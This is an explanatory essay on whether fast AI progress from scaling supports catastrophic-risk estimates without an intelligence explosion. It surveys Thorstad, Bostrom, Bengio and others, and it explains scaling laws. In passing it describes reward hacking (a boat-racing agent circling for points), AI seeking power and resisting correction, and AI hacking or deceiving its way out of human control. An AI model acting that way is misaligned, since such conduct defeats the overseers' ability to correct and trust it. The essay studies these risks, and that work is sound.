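# Does rapid AI progress from scaling support catastrophic risk estimates without recursive self-improvement?

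## What is the dispute about?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or some equally permanent loss. Researchers disagree widely about how large the risk is. A few think extinction is the default outcome of building very capable machines. Others think catastrophe is unlikely but worth guarding against, and some doubt that it deserves even that much concern.

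Much of the disagreement concerns how AI will improve. On one long-standing view, machines will learn to redesign themselves, with each version better at doing so than the last, until they far exceed human intelligence. Some philosophers argue that this prediction has little evidence and that high estimates of catastrophic risk depend too heavily on it. A common reply is that AI does not need to redesign itself to become dangerous. Its abilities grew quickly between 2019 and 2025 because companies bought more computing power, gathered more data and changed how they trained their models. On this view, the danger will arise if that progress continues.

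### How AI systems get better

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers instead of rules a programmer wrote. Training is the process of setting those numbers. To train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text, have it predict how each passage continues, and adjust the numbers slightly so that later predictions improve. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train or run a model.

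Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model tries a task, a scoring procedure assigns a reward to the result, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers need a way to score the task, but they don't need to know how to do it themselves. This is convenient, but the model sometimes learns to score well without doing what the developers intended. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe a program that learned a boat-racing game from a reward for in-game points. It steered the boat in circles to collect points instead of winning the race.

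Scaling means raising capability by increasing compute, data and reinforcement learning. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) reported that each year investment in training the most advanced models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. If all the extra money went on computation, the compute behind a leading model would grow about 4.2-fold a year. Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were more compute, would grow about tenfold a year on these numbers.

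In scaling, people design the AI systems. Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems do this better or faster. An AI that helps engineers write code for its successor contributes to the loop only to the extent that the successor is better at helping.

### The argument from an intelligence explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad credits the mathematician I. J. Good with introducing philosophers to this idea. In 1966 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that it could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

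The modern singularity hypothesis developed from Good's remark. As Thorstad formulates it, recursive self-improvement will produce sustained, accelerating growth in the general intelligence of machines until they are orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average human. This is a much stronger claim than "AI will improve quickly". Intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and most defenders of the hypothesis have had faster growth in mind. In the model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence heads towards infinity after 18 months.

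A milder claim, the weak singularity hypothesis, holds that AI's contribution to AI research brings a period of rapid but not runaway progress. It is easily confused with the stronger claim. Bales and colleagues define the singularity hypothesis as "a period of rapid recursive improvement" once AI can contribute to AI research, which sounds like the milder version, but they too expect such a period to culminate in capabilities far beyond the human level.

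Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built the best-known argument for existential risk on the strong version. Thorstad sets it out as three claims:

1. The singularity hypothesis: self-improving AI will rapidly become superintelligent, that is, far more capable than any human.
2. The orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not care about human welfare.
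3. The instrumental convergence thesis: some subgoals, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and resisting correction, are useful for a wide variety of final goals, so agents with quite different aims have reason to seek power.

Bales and colleagues illustrate instrumental convergence with an AI whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help the AI hire research assistants and buy computers.

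The singularity hypothesis supports this argument in two ways. First, it implies that superintelligence would emerge quickly. Bostrom thinks this would most likely happen over minutes, hours or days, or else over months or a few years, so a single project could pull ahead of every rival before anyone had time to respond. Second, it implies that the resulting system would have what he calls cognitive superpowers, enough to impose its will on humanity. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence then give a reason to expect that its will would be bad for us. The conclusion is that, without significant corrective measures, humanity may soon suffer an existential catastrophe.

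Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's potential for a desirable future. A world in which people survive but machines hold power over them forever could therefore qualify. A disaster that killed millions but left civilisation able to recover would not, although many writers would call it catastrophic. Bales and colleagues use "catastrophic" more loosely, for globally devastating harm as well as for threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. An argument can therefore support a risk of catastrophe in this looser sense without supporting a risk of existential catastrophe.

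Without the singularity hypothesis, the rest of the Bostrom-Yudkowsky argument is only about what AI systems would want. It gives no reason to think they could get it, or get it before people reacted.

### What a risk estimate is

A risk estimate is a probability, usually for a stated period. For example, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2022 that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 was above 10%. No such catastrophe has happened, so the probability can't be calculated from past cases. Authors therefore tend to break the catastrophe into premises, give each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiply. The result falls quickly as premises are added. Four premises at 80% each give about 41%, and four at 50% give about 6%.

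A product of this kind covers only one route to catastrophe, and other routes add to the total. Write S for the singularity hypothesis and C for an existential catastrophe from AI. Then

$$P(C) = P(S)\,P(C \mid S) + P(\neg S)\,P(C \mid \neg S)$$

where the upright bar means "given" and ¬S means that the hypothesis is false. Some invented numbers show why both terms matter. Suppose someone thinks S is as likely as not, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if S is true and 2% if it is false. Their total is 11%. A critic who talks them down to 5% on S brings the total to about 3%. But suppose they had put the chance of catastrophe without S at 10% instead of 2%. Then the same successful critique would move their total only from 15% to 10.5%.

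So even if a critic of the singularity hypothesis is entirely right, a high risk estimate may barely change, depending on the last term.

### The scaling reply

The scaling reply is an attempt to make that last term large. It has four premises:

1. The growth premise: AI capabilities grew rapidly from 2019 to 2025.
2. The no-loop premise: this growth came from more compute, more data and reinforcement learning, and did not come from AI improving AI.
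3. The continuation premise: the growth will last long enough to reach dangerous capability.
4. The danger premise: systems at that level could cause an existential catastrophe.

The conclusion is that a high estimate of existential risk can stand even if the singularity hypothesis is false.

The growth and no-loop premises are claims about the recent past, which measurement can in principle settle, while the continuation premise is a forecast. The danger premise now implicitly includes orthogonality and instrumental convergence, along with the claim about ability that the singularity hypothesis used to provide. Its phrase "could cause" also doesn't give a probability, which an estimate needs. The no-loop premise makes the reply independent of recursive self-improvement. If AI systems were already doing much of the work of improving AI, the recent trend would no longer be an example of progress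 without the loop.

Versions of the reply predate the growth now cited to support it. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), the machine learning researcher Victoria Krakovna wrote that she would consider general AI, meaning AI able to do most tasks that humans can, a threat to humanity's existence even if she could completely rule out an intelligence explosion. She argued that companies and governments gain from more powerful AI and will keep improving it until they hit physical limits, which probably lie above the human level. She also doubted that slower progress would save us, because institutions may fail to keep up with an AI that takes months or even years to reach or pass human level. She still considered an intelligence explosion relatively likely.

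Two years later, in the LessWrong forum post *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, AlexMennen (2017) asked whether AI would first become sufficiently better than human researchers at building AI, which would start recursive self-improvement, or sufficiently better than humanity at getting its way, which would make it dangerous. The danger could come first if writing AI programs happens to be especially hard for AI. AlexMennen offered this only as a plausibility argument, and conceded that without an intelligence explosion AI would surpass humans by a smaller margin, so its attempts to gain power would be more likely to fail.

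The nearest thing to a full statement of the scaling reply is *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues (2025). They observe that larger networks, larger datasets and more computation at the time of use have brought consistent improvements over the last decade, and that progress shows little sign of slowing. They then argue that the risk from AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own, rises with the compute behind them. Dangerous plans take more compute. More capable systems are also better at the skills needed to escape human control, such as hacking and deception, and could do more damage if they escaped. This argument doesn't require recursive self-improvement, but Bengio and colleagues derive no number from it. They call the likelihood of disaster unknown, though not negligible, and base their case for caution on the severity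 of the outcome. That is a good reason for precaution, but it doesn't support the high estimates that the scaling reply is meant to justify.

The 2023 paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, published in *Science* in May 2024, makes the strongest case that progress will continue. They wrote that technology companies had the cash to scale the latest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and they saw no fundamental reason for progress to halt at the human level. But they also wrote that progress in AI enables faster progress in AI, and pointed to assistants that automate programming, data collection and chip design, which is a small loop or the start of one. None of these four works asserts all four premises together, and the no-loop premise is the most conspicuous omission.

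### Three camps

Critics of the singularity hypothesis attack its growth claims. Thorstad, the most careful of them, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reason to expect the sustained acceleration that would carry them far beyond it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a broader attack. It treats Good's intelligence explosion as the foundation of the whole case for existential risk and describes it as sixty years old and without empirical validation. Thorstad does not go that far. He commends Carlsmith and others for trying to argue for existential risk without the singularity hypothesis, but names three hurdles that such arguments must clear.

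Krakovna and Carlsmith think the loop is unnecessary, as do some people who doubt that the loop will happen. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argues that an AI would have good reason to avoid creating an improved successor, since the successor would threaten it much as smarter-than-human AI threatens us. But he accepts that humans might build dangerous superintelligent systems with no help from AI. He adds that in most accounts of AI risk the probability of self-improvement contributes substantially to the total, so for most authors the last term in the formula above does not yet account for the whole estimate.

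Defenders of the recursive self-improvement argument say that such improvement is still a real and central possibility. Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers gave the classic defences. More recently, the research organisation Forethought has published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, on the challenges an explosion would bring, from AI takeover to new weapons, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of when the feedback could run away. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds that growth towards infinity in finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, but it also identifies growth that is faster than exponential without reaching that extreme. It starts from the observation that people increasingly use AI in AI research and development, which makes it harder to assume that there will be no recursive self-improvement.

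Yudkowsky's position shows that the last two camps overlap. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he wrote that most of his earlier case for a sudden takeoff had been about self-improvement. He also drew attention there to how quickly AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program designed by human engineers at DeepMind, had become strong.

Critics and scaling advocates can thus agree that the singularity hypothesis lacks support and still disagree about the risk. They dispute whether fast progress from scaling is enough to justify a high estimate of existential risk without assuming recursive self-improvement, or whether the scaling argument depends on the same kind of extrapolation that the critics reject in the singularity hypothesis.

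## What does the critique of the singularity hypothesis show, and what does it leave open?

Thorstad takes his definition of a singularity hypothesis from a 2012 anthology on the subject. Such a hypothesis is the claim that some quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version he argues against, the quantity is the general intelligence of machines that improve themselves.

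Some critics object only that "intelligence" is hard to define. Thorstad doesn't think this settles anything. In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a podcast interview from October 2025, he credited Chalmers with the answer. If machines' scores on a bundle of IQ tests, school examinations and reasoning benchmarks climbed at an accelerating rate to far beyond the human level, it would be little comfort to hear that the scores don't measure intelligence. So Thorstad grants the concept for the sake of argument and questions the growth instead.

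### How much growth the hypothesis requires

Growth can accelerate in absolute or relative terms. A rise from 2 to 4 units of intelligence is twice as large as a rise from 1 to 2 in absolute terms, but the same in relative terms, because both are doublings. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it accelerates only in absolute terms. Hyperbolic growth accelerates in both, because each doubling takes less time than the one before, and it reaches infinity in finite time.

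Thorstad compares growth patterns by how long intelligence would take to increase a thousandfold. At 2% a year, this would take almost 350 years. At the pace of Moore's law (the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years), it would take twenty. In Bostrom's hyperbolic model, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, has increased a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

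Bostrom starts from a simple equation. The rate at which intelligence improves equals optimisation power, the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, the effort that one more unit of improvement requires. Write $I$ for intelligence as a multiple of its starting level. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as $1/I$, so a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve by a further unit. If people supply a constant effort $c$, then

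$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{c}{1/I} = cI$$

which is ordinary exponential growth, and Bostrom supposes a doubling every 18 months. Now let the system add effort of its own in proportion to its intelligence, starting level with the human effort:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = cI(1+I)$$

Solving this equation reproduces both the 7.5-month doubling and the 18-month limit. Without the system's own contribution, the thousandfold rise would take about fifteen years. So even on Bostrom's generous assumption about recalcitrance, most of the speed comes from recursive self-improvement, and his timetable doesn't hold without it.

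The third part of the definition determines how long the acceleration must last. Chalmers describes a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Other advocates describe machines two or three orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. A short burst of growth won't produce such machines, so Thorstad insists that the growth must be sustained.

In the comments under *Summary*, an outline of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked why a singularity should require more than a few days of explosive growth. Someone who appears to be Thorstad answered that a brief acceleration would give an impressive result, but nothing comparable to crossing the event horizon of a black hole, which is where the word "singularity" comes from. The reader replied that the break comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent agents and no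 longer control their own future. The first answer seems right about what Good and Bostrom meant, but the reader's threshold, which is much lower, matters more for judging how dangerous AI is.

### The reasons for doubt

Thorstad's opening objection concerns the burden of proof. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, meaning it is unlikely before the specific evidence for it comes in. Suppose someone gives a hypothesis one chance in a thousand, then meets evidence ten times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Their probability rises only to about 1%. On this view, showing that explosive growth is physically possible or offering a few suggestive considerations isn't enough to meet the burden.

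The strength of this argument depends on the starting figure, which defenders dispute. Another reader commenting on *Summary* cited research according to which the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run. If so, more acceleration would continue an old pattern. The reader conceded that this doesn't imply a singularity in intelligence, and people also disagree about whether economic history shows acceleration or a few jumps from slower to faster growth.

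The next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy ones are caught first. In the 1950s a billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending yielded more than forty drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. By the 2000s it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 1991 rich countries raised agricultural research spending by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The example closest to AI is Moore's law. Economists who studied the period from 1971 to 2014 found that chip makers kept to the schedule but needed about eighteen times as much research effort by the end. AI researchers might have better memories and work faster, but Thorstad thinks they would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem, whoever works on it. Even a small decline in research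 productivity would become large over many rounds of self-improvement.

Falling productivity doesn't by itself rule out acceleration, however. As the same commenter on *Summary* pointed out, the research output of AI systems could grow faster than the difficulty of improving them, and then progress would speed up even though each doubling was harder than the last. Under Moore's law, for example, a doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies chip capacity about three million times, while the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold. If research effort had grown in proportion to chip capacity, it would have grown much faster than the difficulty. It remains an open question whether AI research effort would grow like that. Many models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns, as Thorstad acknowledges.

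He also concedes that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, though they do threaten an attempt to go many orders of magnitude beyond it.

His third objection is about bottlenecks, single obstacles that hold back a whole process. If a program spends nine-tenths of its running time on steps that engineers can speed up, making those steps a hundred times faster makes the program about nine times faster. Making them instantaneous makes it only ten times faster, because the other tenth of the running time remains. Thorstad expects something similar of self-improving AI. Even if software design took almost no effort, people would still have to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity, and he doesn't find it plausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

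*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* contains a related result about the generation time, which is how long one round of the feedback loop takes. Growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If every new system needed a month of training, for example, growth would remain finite at every date, however large the improvement in each round.

Thorstad argues that a bottleneck would slow self-improvement, but in his summary he writes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. The arithmetic supports the weaker claim. If a tenth of AI research could not be sped up at all, research could still go ten times faster, and a decade of progress would take a year. Most governments would struggle to respond to progress that fast, even though it would not be a singularity.

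The fourth objection is that growth meets physical limits. Packing more transistors into a circuit makes it harder to power without overheating, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times the diameter of a typical atom, so engineers are running out of room to shrink them. Thorstad claims that any route to better AI will eventually meet some limits, and that growth will probably slow while people look for ways round them, though he doesn't claim that AI is near its own limits. This counts heavily against growth that heads to infinity, but less against a rise that stops somewhat above the human level, because the argument doesn't show that the limits are below that point.

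His fifth objection is that performance in areas such as chess and protein folding has risen at best linearly while compute has grown exponentially, so exponential growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in hardware.

Thorstad's five objections give more reason to think the singularity hypothesis is poorly supported than to think it is false. In the abstract of his 2022 working paper, he called the growth assumptions "implausible". In the published version he changed this to "undersupported", which is the better word. He accepts that his objections don't make the hypothesis physically impossible, and says that they place a burden on its defenders. But he also writes in the published paper that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, which the objections don't establish.

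### Why the defences don't meet the burden

Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence he cites the computing pioneer Alan Turing, whose design abilities he considers only somewhat better than an average person's, yet led to the computer. Thorstad replies that nobody can infer a long trend from a single point at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

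Bostrom offers several reasons why recalcitrance might stay low. He suggests that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, or that AI might make rapid progress once its general reasoning was good enough to apply to itself. Thorstad answers that these suggestions restate the hope behind the singularity hypothesis without adding evidence for it. Bostrom also mentions larger datasets, better hardware and improvements to computer emulations of human brains. Thorstad finds all of these plausible as ways to improve AI, and agrees that developers are training systems on ever larger datasets. He denies only that such gains would be sudden, powerful and sustained enough for an explosion. Data and hardware are two of the main inputs to scaling, so on this point Thorstad and the advocate of the scaling reply largely agree about what is happening.

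Bostrom argues that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises by citing Moore's law and assuming that roughly constant effort produced it. That assumption is wrong, because effort rose eighteenfold. Thorstad also concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, which is true if it means the effort behind each doubling. But Bostrom defines it as the effort behind each unit of improvement. Eighteen times the effort now produces an increment three million times larger, so recalcitrance in his sense has fallen steeply, though less steeply than his model requires. Bostrom's derivation therefore fails, but the history of chips doesn't show that self-improvement would slow to a halt. To show that, Thorstad needs his separate claim that intelligence lags far behind hardware.

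### Three hurdles for arguments without the hypothesis

Thorstad does not infer that AI is safe. He commends Carlsmith, Richard Ngo, Adam Bales and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra for trying to do without the singularity hypothesis. But he thinks they have to argue for claims that Bostrom and Yudkowsky could base on an intelligence explosion.

Anyone who estimates catastrophic risk without assuming recursive self-improvement has to explain how AI would gain dominance. In Bostrom's scenario, the leading project can form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. But if powerful systems emerge slowly, rival projects have time to compete and everyone else has time to learn and react.

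They also have to explain how systems without "cognitive superpowers" could cause a catastrophe of the required size. Carlsmith relies on more ordinary abilities: hacking, money, coordination, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad accepts that an AI with these could do harm, but wants a much more detailed argument that the harm would be existential. He notes growing agreement that even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. So showing that rogue systems could wreck financial markets or misfire missiles is not enough.

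They also have to explain why anyone should act now. Safety methods for today's AI may be useless for later kinds, just as methods developed for the logic-based expert systems of earlier decades might be of little use for neural networks. Later generations may also know more and have more money to spend on the problem.

The problem of dominance is greater the more slowly AI emerges, the problem of ability is greater the less powerful AI is, and the problem of urgency is greater the further off AI is. A scaling advocate who expects very capable systems within a few years can therefore answer the problem of urgency more easily than one who expects them in 2070. Dominance and ability bear directly on the probability of catastrophe, while urgency bears on whether spending money on safety today is worthwhile. A catastrophe could be quite likely even if today's research did nothing to prevent it.

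None of this refutes the arguments in question. Someone can accept that the case for existential risk is harder to make without the singularity hypothesis and take no position on whether it can be made. An argument that combines orthogonality and instrumental convergence with some other account of how AI becomes powerful needs separate treatment. Thorstad has written a separate paper on power-seeking. In the Into AI Safety interview, he named power-seeking as one of only two areas where he thought the arguments were good enough to deserve a full academic response.

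Thorstad also says in the interview that he suspects people of reintroducing the hypothesis after claiming to have dropped it. Some longtermists, who think that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority, tell him that they don't need it. But they do need to believe that existential risk is high this century and will then fall by four or five orders of magnitude and stay low, because otherwise humanity probably has no long future to protect. They say the risk will fall because AI will become so capable so fast that it can manage every other danger. Thorstad responds that they have to explain how AI would gain such powers, and that they are relying on a singularity story to do so. The same challenge applies to the scaling reply if its advocates describe systems that have grown gradually and then credit them with the abilities of Bostrom's superintelligence.

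### The quarrel over the weak version

Thorstad told Into AI Safety that one of the two responses he gets to the paper is sympathy. By his account, when he wrote it around 2020 or 2021, people were coming to see the singularity hypothesis as a very strong claim without much data behind it. He said that other arguments for concern about AI, which didn't involve an intelligence explosion, were improving, as was the evidence for them. He didn't say that those arguments had persuaded him, and later in the interview he put AI first among the existential risks that he thinks longtermists exaggerate.

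The other response, which annoys him, is to defend the weak singularity hypothesis and say that nobody ever claimed more. He finds this misleading because, he says, everyone agreed until very recently that the hypothesis involved accelerating growth and a discontinuity, and those who use the weak version cite no earlier source for their definition. He does not object to their making the weaker claim, but he calls it "an entirely different claim" that needs its own discussion.

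Defenders of the weak version argue that it was always the important one, because it is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong version, the arguments for it are considerably better, and the objections to it are much weaker. The talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that it is credible that recursive self-improvement could change the abilities of AI systems in ways that matter for safety within a short time.

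Thorstad has the better case on the history, since Bostrom, Chalmers and Good were plainly not predicting a few years of brisk progress. But the weak version could be new and still be true, and much of his own paper helps its case. He allows that diminishing returns may hardly affect a modest advance. A bottleneck that rules out infinite growth can leave room for a tenfold acceleration, and physical limits count against a short advance only if they are close. In a footnote, he sets aside some weaker economic claims as highly contentious but deserving of serious consideration. His objections to the strong hypothesis therefore don't automatically apply to the weak one.

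The claim that a short period of rapid progress would be "nearly as worrying" is harder to accept. Such a period would give rivals and governments less time to react, which would help with the hurdle about dominance, but it wouldn't give AI systems the superpowers. The danger would depend on how capable the systems were when the period began and how far they advanced before it ended, and the weak hypothesis specifies neither. Six months of research at ten times the usual speed would equal five years at the old pace, but it remains to be shown whether that would take AI from a useful assistant to something that could overpower humanity.

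Advocates of the scaling reply also cannot simply adopt the weak version. On that version AI still contributes to AI research, whereas the no-loop premise is that recent growth did not come from such contributions. Someone who argues from scaling and then turns to the weak hypothesis when the trend looks too slow is making a different argument.

### Which premises of the scaling reply are affected

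Thorstad's objections barely weaken the growth premise. He grants that machines may come meaningfully close to human intelligence, and that hardware and datasets have grown rapidly. Only his point about sublinear growth counts against the premise, since an advocate might mistake a steep rise in compute for an equally steep rise in ability. His objections don't affect the no-loop premise, because a critic of recursive self-improvement has no reason to deny that recent progress happened without it.

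Some of Thorstad's objections apply to the continuation premise even without recursive self-improvement. His evidence that ideas become harder to find comes from drugs, crops and computer chips, where human researchers did the work. Bottlenecks and physical limits also constrain any technology, whether or not it improves itself. On the other hand, Moore's law held for more than forty years despite an eighteenfold fall in research productivity, because companies kept increasing their research effort. Thorstad calls such increases unsustainable, but these continued for decades. The scaling reply also doesn't need intelligence to rise a thousandfold, so his demand for extraordinary evidence has less force against it. Whether scaling alone supports catastrophic risk estimates depends on how long developers can keep raising the inputs and how far today's systems are from dangerous ones.

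Thorstad offers no forecast on either point. In the Into AI Safety interview, he said that people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up both make a very optimistic assumption about how fast and how far it will progress, and that he doesn't always see the grounds he would like for thinking that radically superintelligent AI is close. He was nearly as critical of sceptics who say AI will never do something and then see it done six months later. He asks for reasons to expect the growth to continue but does not predict that it will stop.

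He presses hardest on the danger premise, with the hurdles about dominance and ability. In the earlier formula, his five objections lower $P(S)$, the probability of the singularity hypothesis, while these two hurdles concern $P(C \mid \neg S)$, the probability of catastrophe if the hypothesis is false. He gives no figure for the second probability. His comparison with nuclear weapons is a reason to doubt that it is high, but it covers only one means of destruction and omits the case where people survive under permanent machine control.

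## How can AI improve quickly without improving itself?

The scaling reply depends on AI getting much better when people put more resources into it, even if no AI ever helps to design another. Since 2020, researchers have studied one way this happens, starting with how well language models predict text. Their results explain why progress has been both fast and expensive.

### What more compute buys

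A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss, or prediction error, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 5% would have a loss of about 3.0, and at 10% the loss would be about 2.3.

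Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between a thousand and a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They found that if developers enlarge the model and the dataset along with the compute, the loss follows a power law:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, and $C_0$ is a constant that depends on details such as how developers split text into tokens. The relation held while compute rose by a factor of about a hundred million.

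Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. A model with a loss of 3.0 would drop to about 2.67, and the typical probability it gives to the right token would rise from 5% to about 7%. Reducing the loss by another 11% requires another tenfold increase in compute. Halving it takes twenty doublings of compute, or about a million times as much.

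Scaling is expensive but reliably improves models. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 barely altered the loss. A company could therefore build a better model by enlarging an existing design, without waiting for a new idea. It could also estimate the result before spending the money. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. In the same paper's literature survey, nearly all studies that fit a simple power law report an exponent of about 0.05.

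Nobody has derived the law from first principles, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of it. It also can't hold for ever, because no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers therefore often add a floor, $L_\infty$, below which the loss cannot fall:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, calls this a local empirical model because the exponent can differ from one range of experiments to another.

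Kaplan and colleagues underestimated how much text a large model needs. On their advice, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, or about 3.2 times each in this case. Kaplan's team had skewed its comparison by using the same training length and schedule for every model and working mostly with small ones.

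Hoffmann's team tested their rule against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of text. They used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks and took less compute to run. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that other groups have replicated the equal-scaling rule, although one of them found that a model of a given size needs less text when the text is better.

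Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula in which the loss is a floor plus two terms, one that shrinks as the model grows and one that shrinks as the amount of training text grows. Enlarging only the model eventually barely reduces the loss, because the text term stays the same. Scaling therefore requires more data as well as larger models, and a hundredfold increase in compute calls for about ten times as much text.

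### Learning from checked answers and thinking for longer

After pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning. It works best on tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. The model writes out its reasoning as well as an answer, and after many rounds it tends to reason at greater length, check its own work and abandon approaches that fail. Developers scale this training by running more attempts and collecting more tasks with reliable checks.

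In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. Getting better at algebra this way doesn't by itself make the model better at building models. The process isn't recursive self-improvement if people choose the tasks, write the checks and design the training procedure, because people are then doing the work that improves the model.

Inference scaling means getting better answers by spending more compute each time someone uses a model. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or it can make several attempts and keep the best. Suppose it has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a program can recognise a correct solution. Ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success, with no change to the model. Twenty attempts raise the chance only to 99%, so returns diminish here too. Inference scaling also adds a cost to every question, whereas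 a developer pays for training once.

The two methods reinforce each other, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI released the first such "reasoning models", o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Its announcement included a chart showing that accuracy on a mathematics competition for strong high school students rose steadily with the compute spent on both training and answering. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that the chart's compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy takes several times as much compute as the one before. *Humanity in the Age of AI* makes the stronger claim that gains from reasoning stop after two to four additional steps, which is hard to reconcile with the chart.

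These methods have been a main source of progress since late 2024. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, follows an index that combines results from many tests. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of its research on the subject, reports that on some tests reasoning models were as large an improvement as the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Another analysis on the list found that GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up the later stages of training on a smaller model.

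Up to 2024, "scaling" mostly meant enlarging pre-training, where a well-tested law predicted the gain in advance. Since then it has depended more on reinforcement learning and inference. No public law for these has been tested over a comparable range, and Ord estimates that reinforcement learning needs far larger increases in compute for the same benefit. The switch was also a new idea that people came up with, and a forecaster who extended the older trend in 2024 would have missed it.

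### Adding up the growth

If $C$ is training compute and $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, then effective compute is

$$E = C \times A$$

and the yearly growth factors multiply.

Training compute is the better measured of the two. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for the leading language models since 2020 (90% interval: four to six times). It also estimates that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and that since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, close to the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that growth comes from higher spending.

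Efficiency is much harder to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score. They then modelled the score as

$$S = k \log F + b$$

where $F$ is training compute, $k$ is the gain in score from more compute, and $b$ stands for the quality of the methods. To estimate $k$, they compared models of different sizes that a single developer had trained with the same recipe. Whatever compute left unexplained in other models went into $b$. They found that $b$ rose by about 0.30 a year, and with $k$ at 0.168 this means that the compute needed to reach a given score fell about sixfold a year.

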